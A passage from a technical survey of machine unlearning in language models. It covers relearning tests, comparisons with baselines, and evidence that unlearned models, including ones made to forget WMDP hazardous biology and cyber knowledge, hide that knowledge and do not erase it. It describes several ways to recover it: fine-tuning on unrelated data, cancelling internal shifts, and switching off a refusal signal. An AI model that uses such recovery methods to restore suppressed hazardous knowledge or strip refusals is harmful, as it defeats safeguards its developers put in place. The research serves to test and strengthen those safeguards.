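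$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}},$$

with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. On the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The measure overstates recovery a little, because a model that knows nothing still guesses some answers correctly. In the example above it would be 89% instead of 85%, and the never-trained model would score 28%. The correction is too small to change the conclusion that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

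Sondej and Yang blame the 5% allowance for this. Allowing still more damage didn't make the forgetting last. On Years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and accuracy on the held-out facts still recovered to a high level. Because the retraining didn't include those facts, this result is better evidence than the Yi-6B repairs that a badly damaged model can keep what it was meant to lose, though it covers only one method and one dataset.

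The results differed on Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on newly taught facts may understate both how much knowledge survives unlearning and how much damage unlearning does.

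In an earlier version of the paper, the birthdays did come back, but the dataset contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. A small flaw in a dataset can evidently change the result of the test.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. The first half still held the birthdays because it hadn't changed. The held-out facts test brought accuracy back to 83%.

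### What to compare a recovery with

The most important comparison is with a model that never learned the facts but gets the same retraining. For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger trained a Llama model that had never seen any of them on four-fifths of the list. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they took the best of many runs. They couldn't do the same for the other datasets, since nobody has a Llama 3 model trained without text about the twentieth century. For those datasets, the result depends on how well they chose the facts.

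The never-trained model needs the same training because its score may rise too. In *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi studied knowledge-graph embeddings, simple models that store people, places and other things as lists of numbers and use them to rank possible facts. Facts in such a graph often predict one another. If the graph still shows where someone's parents and siblings live, for example, even a model that never saw the person's own address may guess the right city. Fazel and colleagues therefore count only the recovery that exceeds the never-trained model's:

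$$\text{Leakage}=(M_{u,\text{after}}-M_{u,\text{before}})-(M_{n,\text{after}}-M_{n,\text{before}}),$$

where $M$ measures how highly a model ranks the forgotten facts, $u$ marks the unlearned model and $n$ the never-trained one. In one case, training on other true facts restored 76% of what unlearning should have erased, over and above the never-trained model's gain. They chose the training settings that produced the most leakage, so this figure describes a bad case and not a typical one.

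The same correction applies to the example with 100 facts. If the never-trained model had risen from 5 to 9 correct answers, the facts would not have been fully independent, and the estimate of what survived would fall from 85% to

$$\frac{16-9}{18-9}\approx 78\%.$$

The original model should get the same training, because the training can lower a score. If the original model falls from 90% to 70%, an unlearned model that reaches 65% has recovered nearly everything it could. Deeb and Roger correct for this drop by dividing the unlearned model's score by the original model's score after training.

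The size of the rise can also be misleading. A model whose accuracy rises from 25% to 50% gains more than one that goes from 45% to 55%, but it ends up less accurate. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared the accuracy that methods reached after relearning, at points where unlearning had lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount.

The training may also have restored only the answer format. A damaged model may have lost the ability to reply with one of four letters, and training on a few hundred questions will restore it. Guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%, or somewhat more if the questions contain a giveaway such as a longer correct option, so format alone can explain a rise to that level. It can explain a much larger rise when the score depends on how fluent or relevant an answer is. A simple check is to ask questions in the same format about facts the model was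 never supposed to lose. If those scores rise just as much, the format is a likely explanation.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, distinguished more finely between learning a fact and other exposure to its terms. The study trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on made-up facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Some copies learned the fact. Others saw the name and the answer just as often but never together, and a third group learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then fine-tuned all the copies on about 3,000 new facts, which made them forget much of what they had learned, and finally taught them the correct answer.

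The copies that had once known the fact relearned it fastest, in about 0.7 fewer training steps than copies that had seen the words separately. That difference is 18% of the roughly four steps that a completely new fact took. Copies that had learned the wrong answer had no detectable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the difference. But these copies may have had to overcome the wrong answer, which could have hidden a small benefit from practice.

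Given Zhou's result, retraining a model on the forgotten facts can help test whether any trace of them survived. Unusually fast relearning suggests that something did, provided the comparison model was trained on everything except the fact, but eventual relearning alone proves little. The effect Zhou found was small, and the model had forgotten the facts through ordinary fine-tuning, not through an unlearning method.

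### Recovery from loosely related text

Early relearning tests often trained a model on text that answered some of the test questions. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to separate "relearning" from plain "learning" by using text that didn't contain the answers. They taught the small model Phi-1.5 about the invented authors in TOFU and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it on material that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked for the titles of the others. After 30 training steps, it succeeded in 40% of cases. A model trained only on the one-book material never succeeded.

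In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7b memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it by gradient ascent. They next trained the model on general descriptions of the main characters, with none of the novel's text, and asked it to continue 15 passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, unlearning had reduced the overlap with the real text from 0.84 to 0.19, and the new training raised it to 0.78. The descriptions could not have taught the model the novel's exact wording, so the text must have survived in the weights.

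The result on hazardous biology and computer security is less conclusive. After gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B, the average score a judge model gave its answers fell from 5.92 to 1.27 out of 10. The score rose to 6.20 after training on general passages about related subjects. But the unlearned model had been producing garbled text, so some of the rise may have come from restored fluency rather than restored knowledge. The experiment also didn't include a never-trained model for comparison.

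Hu and colleagues thought that recovery depended on how strongly the retraining text was associated with the lost knowledge. To test this, they had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" sometimes appeared together. After unlearning, they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced "Mark" next in every test. It did so in 23% of tests when the pair had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

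They also trained on other text. Lists of women's names brought the pair back 20% of the time, and gibberish did so 9% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, even though it contained half of the lost pair. This suggests that the form of the text mattered as well as the words in it.

### Similar sentences matter more than similar topics

A later benchmark, BLUR, found that text closer to the forgotten subject brought back more of it, which seemed to confirm that topic was decisive. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that some models had trained for longer, because the training sets differed in size and one pass through a larger set takes more steps. When they gave every model the same number of steps and used its best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test,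 the meaningless placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

They then compared topic and sentence structure directly. They made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested it by asking for each author's full name, given details such as a birthplace in Kuwait City and a date of birth. One training set asked other things about the same authors. The other asked for full names in the same kind of sentence, but about different authors. Yoon and colleagues measured how alike two sentences were by

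$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

Under all three unlearning methods, training on questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored names within a few training steps. The questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though they contained some of the missing names. One of them asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, with Kuwait City given as the answer. The never-trained model scored 0% with either training set,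 so neither set taught it the names in a usable form.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words unlearning suppresses. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" has a standard part, shared by many answers, and a name. As unlearning continued, the loss rose more on the standard part than on the name. The model had largely lost the ability to produce the standard wording that leads to the name, and training on similar sentences restored it.

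This may also be why the held-out facts test works so well. The facts used for training don't reveal the scored ones, but both are tested with the same kind of question. If unlearning has mainly suppressed answers to that kind of question, training the model on some of the facts can also make it answer correctly about the others again.

### Recovery without any forgotten examples

Knowledge is hard to define exactly in language models, and a model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten is often unavailable for comparison. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by studying small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. In their main experiment, a classifier learned to sort photographs into ten classes and then unlearned 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes.

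After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, close to that of a classifier trained without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained both kinds of classifier further on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods but stayed at about 50% for the classifier never trained on them. Those unlearned classifiers must therefore have kept something specific to the forgotten pictures.

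The experiment needed unusual pictures because a classifier will recognise an aeroplane in a typical photograph even if it has never seen that photograph, so a correct answer doesn't show that it remembers the picture. When the pictures were typical or chosen at random, a classifier that had never been trained on them already labelled almost all of them correctly. The same problem arises with facts that a language model could guess.

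Adding some of the forgotten pictures to the training data slightly raised accuracy on the rest for the classifier that had not originally been trained on them, presumably because unusual aeroplanes share some features. This rise disappeared when the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes, but several unlearned classifiers still recovered to nearly 100%. Replacing the retain set with new pictures weakened the recovery, so training on familiar examples seems to help restore others learned alongside them.

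Some methods resisted recovery much better, and these had generally moved the weights further from their original values. One of them added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retain set. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. This pattern fits the experiments in which Lee and colleagues damaged and rebuilt language models, though such small image classifiers may not be a good guide to how language models store facts.

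### When nothing comes back

A failed recovery shows only that training with those settings didn't bring the knowledge back. In one of the TOFU experiments by Hu and colleagues, a model had unlearned the book title *Le Petit Sultan*. After 15 steps of relearning, it gave an invented title. After 30 steps it gave the correct one, and after 48 steps it gave another wrong one that imitated a title in the training text. Someone who had checked only at step 15 or step 48 would have concluded that the title was gone.

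The training settings matter as much as the number of steps. Deeb and Roger normally tried six learning rates, but they searched more widely when they tested a model protected by RepNoise. They then recovered as much knowledge as from an unprotected model. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA brought forgotten names back faster than training all the weights. A test can therefore recover knowledge that another test misses, even if the other uses more compute.

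The result also depends on how the model is tested. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but not its ability to complete sentences on the same subject. In the 2026 study *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, unlearned models seemed to match a model that had never learned the facts when the test used the same wording as the unlearning. On reworded versions of the facts, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than that model's, so they had kept knowledge that the first comparison missed.

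A negative result can be hard to interpret, as a remedy proposed by Yoon and colleagues shows. They reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model couldn't succeed by suppressing one kind of sentence. After 50 unlearning steps, training on similar questions about other authors no longer brought back any names. The loss had also risen about equally on the names and on the standard wording, which suggests that unlearning had reached the names themselves. But the training questions now looked much less like the text used for unlearning, with a similarity of 0.22 instead of 0.45. The names may have been gone, or the questions may have been too different from that text to bring them back. Training on questions matched to the reworded forget set would help to tell which.

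The held-out facts test is also limited, because it relies on the training facts and the scored facts being hidden in the same way, so that training on some recovers the rest. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact separately, and then the test might recover nothing even though every fact was still in the weights.

Severe collapse creates a problem for any relearning test, and Zhou ran into it too. To erase the last difference between copies that had learned a fact and copies that hadn't, the study trained both on wrong answers at a high learning rate. The difference nearly vanished, but only because both had been reduced to guessing and could barely predict ordinary text, so Zhou excluded these models.

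## What is broken inside a model that no longer shows the knowledge

A relearning test can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but it doesn't locate the fault that hid the knowledge. The fault could be in the weights that store the facts, the layers that process the question, or the last step, which turns the model's internal numbers into an answer. Its location affects how much general performance the model loses and how easily training can repair the fault.

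### One push on four scores

Suppose a model reads a multiple-choice question and gives each of the four letters a score $s_i$. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The right answer is B, and the model knows it. Now something in the last layer adds 4 to the score of D.

| Answer | Original score | Original probability (%) | Score after the push | Probability after the push (%) |
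|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| B (right) | 5.0 | 91.0 | 5.0 | 36.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 60.7 |

The model now answers D, although its score for B is the same as before and every earlier layer works as it did.

Changing a single weight can cause this. The last layer computes each answer's score as $s_i = w_i\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation vector and $w_i$ is the list of weights for answer $i$. If one element of $h$ is about 10 on every text, raising D's weight on that element by 0.4 adds about 4 to D's score on every question. The model will then choose D wherever D had trailed by less than that. If this happens on every question, and the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, accuracy drops to 25%. In free writing, raising the score of one common word in a similar way could reduce accuracy to zero.

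Repairing the model takes an equally small change. Further training on multiple-choice questions about any subject would lower that weight again, since the push now causes errors on all of them. The Yi-6B models that recovered from collapse had also shifted only slightly by PCA distance, which fits a fault of this kind but doesn't prove one. The forum post *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* claims more generally that most unlearning methods suppress behaviour while changing the weights rather little.

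### When equal outputs come apart

A fault can also stay invisible in the outputs until someone trains the model again. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) works out when this happens. Let $\phi_{\text{unl}}(x)$ be the representation of a text $x$ just before the last layer in the unlearned model, and $\phi_{\text{retr}}(x)$ the same thing in a model retrained without the forget set. With the unlearned model's last layer $W$ on top of both, the outputs are identical if

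$$W^{\top}\left(\phi_{\text{retr}}(x)-\phi_{\text{unl}}(x)\right)=0 \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The two representations can still differ a lot, as long as they differ only in directions that $W$ ignores.

In an invented example, each representation has two numbers and the output is a single score. The last layer has weights $(1,0)$, so only the first number affects the score. The unlearned model represents some text as $(2,3)$ and the retrained one as $(2,0)$, and both get a score of 2. The 3 might be a leftover of the forgotten material. One training step, on an example that the unlearned model represents as $(1,1)$, then adds half of that vector to the weights, which become $(1.5,\,0.5)$. The scores are now 4.5 and 3, because the leftover now affects the output.

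After one such step with a training example $x_{\text{ft}}$, the outputs stay equal only if

$$\left(\phi_{\text{retr}}(x)-\phi_{\text{unl}}(x)\right)^{\top}\phi_{\text{unl}}(x_{\text{ft}})=0 \quad\text{for every } x.$$

A hidden difference is very unlikely to meet this condition for many different training examples. The result covers only changes to the last layer, but it helps explain why a model can match one never trained on the knowledge almost perfectly and then relearn it much faster.

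### Hidden answers in public models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), written partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap looked for such faults in publicly available models that had gone through unlearning on the computer-security part of WMDP. An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running total that passes through the layers, so they could compare what each neuron contributed before and after unlearning. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes such comparisons easier to interpret.

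Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge and not to remove it. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives figures for 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions. On the usual test, where the model picks a letter, some of the models scored close to 25%. The researchers then took the letters away and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the wording of the four answers. For an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, a model's log-probability after the question $x$ is

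$$\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(a_k\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}).$$

By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A push towards D, as in the example above, would ruin a model's score on the letter test without changing its score on this one.

The count is suggestive, but a model can rank the right answer first for poor reasons, such as its wording sounding the most natural. The original model will have got some questions right this way. Testing a never-trained model would show how many, but the report gives no figure for one. Nine of the 23 models also fell short of that standard.

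Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found that accuracy measured from a model's internal scores closely tracked accuracy in its written answers, so they think a change in answer format is unlikely to be hiding the knowledge. If they are right, most unlearned models have a more complicated fault than a preference for one letter.

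Experiments on the models' internals provide stronger evidence. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the models' internal signals in a common direction whenever the models read a computer-security question. According to 凤凰网, cancelling that shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single correction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the answers must have come from the rest of the model. In a few other models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some right answers moved back to first place. That result is a little harder to interpret, because the restored neurons might carry some of the facts themselves.

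The report describes two ways in which unlearning hid the answers:

- In some models, text about computer security sets off a disturbance that scrambles the later computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden reaction that only certain inputs trigger. The methods with the most convincing scores on the letter test belong to this group.
- In others, the answer seems to take shape in the middle layers, and the model then suppresses it close to the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, a simplified version of NPO called SimNPO, and a method called TAR all work this way. They drove neurons that are active on every kind of text to between 3 and 50 times their usual level, and TAR drove some to hundreds of times.

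A third possibility is that the model has learned to refuse, but the only clean test found no sign of this. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small forum project, examined six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning on the biology part of WMDP. The signal behind refusals could be found and switched off without side effects in only one of them, which was made with a variant of RMU. Switching it off cut that model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero but didn't improve its accuracy on the biology questions. The margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

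### What an always-active fault does to everything else

If unlearning amplifies neurons that are active on all text, it should damage the model's output on all text. Suppose such a neuron normally adds 0.2 to the score of some useless word. At 21 times its usual level, it adds 4.2, whether the text is a question about malware or a recipe. A handful of these neurons could ruin a model's general performance without changing its stored facts. This is one possible explanation for why collapse would usually hide knowledge rather than remove it, but the published figures for these neurons don't include how much general performance each model lost.

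The loss need not be total. Training on a retain set can adjust other parts of the model to cancel the push on ordinary text, so two models with equally inflated neurons may differ greatly in how well they work. This may be part of why gradient ascent alone destroys a model so quickly, while NPO with a retain term does much better.

The same fault would explain why training on unrelated text can bring knowledge back. An inflated neuron causes errors on every text, so training on almost any data will push it down again. In the forum project, the gradient-difference model had collapsed to 24.9% on MMLU and 26.4% on the biology questions, close to guessing on both. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 54.7% and 54.1%, compared with the original model's 73.2% on the biology questions. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* treats this case as ambiguous,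 since the biology score may have risen only because the whole model improved. But school mathematics doesn't teach biology, and a general ability to read and compare four options can't by itself take a model to 54%. Some knowledge of biology must have survived the collapse, even if it was partly ordinary rather than hazardous knowledge.

A disturbance that only certain subjects trigger can leave general performance nearly intact, so a good MMLU score doesn't show that unlearning has removed anything. Training on unrelated subjects can still undo the disturbance, even though text on those subjects shouldn't trigger it. This happened with RMU, which is designed to scramble the activations on forget text. Fine-tuning the RMU model on the mathematics problems raised its biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2%. The weights used for mathematics must therefore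 be connected somehow to the weights that hide the biology knowledge.

### Reading knowledge directly from small networks

Researchers can read a fact directly from the weights of a small enough network, but not yet from those of a large model. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues trained two-layer networks to recognise when a logical formula is true. One formula has 16 variables, divided into four groups of four called clauses. Each clause represents a fact, and the formula is true if all four variables in any one clause are true.

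In the first layer, "positive" neurons have large weights on the variables of particular clauses and activate when those variables are all true. "Negative" neurons suppress false positives caused by stray variables. Anyone can read which clauses the network has learned from its weights.

A small reduction in weights can hide a clause, as a hypothetical neuron shows. The neuron has a weight of 1 on each of the clause's four variables and responds when the total exceeds 3.5, so all four must be true. If unlearning lowers each weight to 0.85, the total never exceeds 3.4 and the network stops recognising the clause, but the four weights still mark it out as clearly as before. If later training raises them to 0.9, the total can reach 3.6 and the network recognises the clause again.

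Kodama and colleagues tested three ways of erasing a clause. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, the task vector method, they fine-tuned a copy of the network to recognize the clause better, worked out how the weights had changed, and applied the opposite change to the original. For the third, they distilled the network into a new one that started with random weights, using only examples of the other clauses. They chose settings that reduced recognition of the target clause to zero while keeping recognition of the others as high as possible.

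Afterwards, they trained each network on the other clauses for up to 60 steps. They counted the erased clause as recovered if the network recognised it in at least 80% of cases. The table also gives the distance between the neurons' weights on the clauses before and after erasure, where 0 means the weights point in the same direction and 1 means they are at a right angle.

| Method | Recovered when clauses have separate variables (%) | Recovered when clauses share variables (%) | Distance from original weights |
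|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46 | 83 | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 83 | 100 | 0.003–0.017 |
| Distillation | 0 | 6 | 0.97–1.01 |

Recovery was more common when the clauses shared variables, as we would expect if shared representations help restore knowledge. But it also happened often enough without shared variables that they can't be the whole explanation.

The distance for distillation is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because two networks that start from different random weights will usually assign clauses to different neurons. The distance could therefore be close to 1 even if both knew the target. The failure to recover is better evidence. Training on all the clauses, including the erased one, didn't bring it back within 60 steps, though training on that clause alone did so in about 14 to 17.

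To find out how unrelated training restores a clause, they compared two changes in the weights. Let $d_0$ be the difference that erasure made and $d_f$ the difference that the later training made. They split $d_f$ into a part along the same line as $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

$$\text{parallel fraction}=\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}.$$

For the erased clause, the average was 0.98 or higher with both gradient ascent and the task vector. A random change to four weights would average only about 0.42, so random drift doesn't explain the recovery.

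Kodama and colleagues conclude that the later training reversed the erasure. They are probably right, but the fraction of 0.98 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It shows that both changes lie along one line, but not the direction of the second change. The variables within a clause are also interchangeable, so any training will tend to raise or lower their weights together, which alone would increase the fraction. The return of the clause itself, rather than the fraction, shows that the weights often moved back.

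These networks are also a counterexample to Sondej and Yang's rule that forgetting lasts if it does no other damage. Gradient ascent and the task vector, with settings chosen to spare the other clauses, removed all sign of the target clause, but later training on the other clauses often restored it. Erasure had hardly moved the weights, so the later training had little to undo.

### Neurons that learn to oppose an answer

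Besides weakening the neurons that support an answer, unlearning can strengthen others that oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, call the second kind spurious unlearning neurons. They measured how each neuron affects the probability $P$ of the answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. The derivative is the amount by which $P$ would change if the activation rose slightly. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 has an influence of 0.2 in favour of the answer, and a negative result means that it works against the answer.

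Removing a fact from a model should shrink the influences in favour of it, while hiding the fact should increase the influences against it. Yang and colleagues made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn facts about celebrities, such as which country someone comes from, and added up both changes over the neurons where each was largest. For most unlearning methods, the influences against the fact grew more than the influences in favour of it shrank.

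They then designed a method, SSIUU, that discourages new opposition. It starts from gradient difference and adds a penalty whenever the influence of an opposing neuron changes from one step $t-1$ to the next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIUU}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\left\lVert A_i^{(t-1)}-A_i^{(t)}\right\rVert .$$

$I^-$ is the set of neurons with a negative influence, $F$ is the forget set, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If the penalty blocks the easy way of lowering $P$, training has to weaken the neurons that support the answer.

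Some relearning tests trained the model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and scored it on the rest. Others used 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Before unlearning, the model answered 91.9% of the forget set and 89.2% of the retain set correctly.

| Method | Retain accuracy after unlearning (%) | Forget accuracy after training on 10% of the facts (%) | After training on 30% (%) | After training on Alpaca (%) |
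|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| RMU | 77.8 | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| SSIUU | 84.7 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

The fairest comparison is between SSIUU and gradient difference, because they differ mainly in the penalty. On Llama, the penalty reduced recovery by more than half in every test and preserved the retain set slightly better. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the improvement was smaller in two of the three tests. The penalty lowered accuracy from 42.9% to 29.4% after training on 30% of the facts, and from 23.3% to 13.0% after training on Alpaca. NPO and RMU left Llama with almost the same retain accuracy, yet far more knowledge came back after RMU when the training used some of the forgotten facts. The amount of damage therefore did not predict how well the forgetting would last.

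The lower scores in the table may not reflect any surviving knowledge. Unlearning stopped when forget accuracy reached about 33%, the level expected from guessing, but the reported scores start from zero, which suggests the tests counted only questions the unlearned model was getting wrong. A model that merely changed its guesses would get some of those right. Several of the scores also look like simple fractions (14.29% is one in seven), so the tests may have used only a few dozen questions.

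The influence measure has a weakness of its own. By the rules of calculus,

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}=P\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial h_i},$$

so all the influences tend to shrink as $P$ approaches zero. The push on D in the first example would lower the measured support for B without touching any neuron that supports it. When Yang and colleagues report that SSIUU reduces support for the forgotten facts in every layer, this could be a consequence of the lower probability and not a sign of removal. The relearning results are the better argument for their method.

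### From small networks and multiple-choice tests to large models

The two-layer network shows that unrelated training can restore erased knowledge without any examples of it, and suggests a reason. It can't show how often this happens in a language model, where a fact is not a group of four variables and nobody can list in advance the weights that encode it. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

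A model's size may affect whether wrecking its general performance removes the knowledge. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many MLP neurons each of 23 open models must keep on a token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. With many more neurons in use on each token, a large model has more places where unlearning could hide a fact and more that unrelated training could disturb. Which matters more is an open question.

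Inspecting the weights of large models directly is one way to narrow the gap. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues project parts of the weights onto the vocabulary to see which words each part makes more likely. They use this to find "concept vectors" and propose checking whether unlearning changes them. This check doesn't depend on how a question is worded, and a collapsed model can't pass it just by failing to answer, but it can miss knowledge that has no recognisable vector.

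Most of the evidence about large models comes from multiple-choice questions, and Li and colleagues present WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. When a model ranks the right answer first, this shows that its weights still help distinguish that answer from three wrong ones, but not that it could produce the answer without being shown it, let alone use it. The NPO model in *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* gained 22.5 points on the biology questions after the mathematics training, but produced incoherent text when asked to write freely.

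The project's author also read what two RMU-type models wrote on questions where an internal correction had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The explanation supported the answer in only 40% and 47% of cases. On questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, the figures were only 63% and 60%. Much of the incoherence was therefore already there before the correction. The samples were small, but they suggest that the letter scores overstate recovery by a moderate amount.

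## Does survival mean that the knowledge is stored in several places?

A forgotten fact may return after retraining because the model had stored it twice and unlearning missed one of the copies. This explanation works only if the missed copy was inactive until retraining activated it. Otherwise, the model would have kept answering correctly after unlearning.

Knowledge could also survive without being stored in several places. The model may spread a single memory across many weights, so that unlearning weakens it without erasing it. Or the memory may be intact, but a fault elsewhere in the model, such as suppression near the output, keeps it out of the answer. To remove a fact for good, a developer would have to find every copy if there were several, but one well-targeted change could be enough to destroy a single memory.

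### Copies, thin spread and a broken route

The three explanations predict different results when researchers damage a model and retrain it.

| Explanation | Deleting one part of the model | Adding a little noise to every weight | Retraining on some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | No effect until the last working copy goes | Weaker effect, because errors in the copies partly cancel | Other facts return only if the training switches on an unused copy |
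| One memory spread thinly | Many facts get slightly worse | Many facts get slightly worse | Other facts improve as the weights move back |
| Intact memory, broken route | Facts stored in that part go, or all facts go if the part belongs to the route | Little effect unless the noise breaks the route | All the facts return together, often quickly |

More than one of these explanations could easily apply to the same model. It might have backup copies of well-known facts but only a single faint trace of an obscure one. The table shows why the held-out facts test can't settle the question by itself, since held-out facts can return under any of the three explanations.

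### A toy example with no copies

Suppose a model holds a score for each of six facts, and an answer counts as right if the score is within 2 of the correct value. Each score is the sum of a shared part $g$ and a part $u_i$ that belongs to fact $i$ alone:

$$s_i = g + u_i .$$

The shared part is 20, and the six separate parts are 6, −6, 4, −4, 5 and −5. The model holds each of these seven numbers only once, and wiping any of them ruins at least one fact.

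Suppose we damage the model in one of two ways. We either lower the shared part from 20 to 14, or keep it at 20 and lower all the separate parts to zero. In both cases, the model gets all six facts wrong. We then retrain it on facts A to D, leaving out E and F.

| Fact | Correct score | Shared part damaged | Then retrained on A–D | Separate parts wiped | Then retrained on A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
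| A | 26 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| C | 24 | 18 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| D | 16 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| E (left out) | 25 | 19 | 23.8 | 20 | 20 |
| F (left out) | 15 | 9 | 13.8 | 20 | 20 |

To see where these numbers come from, let $e_i$ be the amount by which a score falls short of its correct value. Ordinary training on the squared error changes the two kinds of part by

$$\Delta g = \eta\,(e_A+e_B+e_C+e_D), \qquad \Delta u_i = \eta\, e_i ,$$

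where $\eta$ is the step size. After damage to the shared part, A to D all fall short by 6. Their errors add up, so the shared part moves four times as far as any separate part. By the end of training it has risen by 4.8, and the separate parts of A to D have each risen by 1.2. E and F gain the same 4.8 without any training of their own, which is enough to make both answers right again.

Once the separate parts are gone, the errors of A to D are 6, −6, 4 and −4. These cancel, so the shared part doesn't move. If the errors didn't cancel exactly, the shared part would move a little, but that couldn't restore both E and F. Their correct scores are 10 apart, and the shared part adds the same amount to each.

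The example also illustrates numerically Sondej and Yang's explanation of why gradient-based unlearning is so easy to reverse. When a training step lowers all six scores equally, six-sevenths of the change is in the shared part. With a hundred facts, that fraction would be 99%.

In a language model, the shared part might be a set of neurons that respond to a relation, such as "is the chief executive of", regardless of the company. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes neurons in Llama 2 that each encode one fact from those used for every fact of the same kind.

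### Networks that regained what they had not practised

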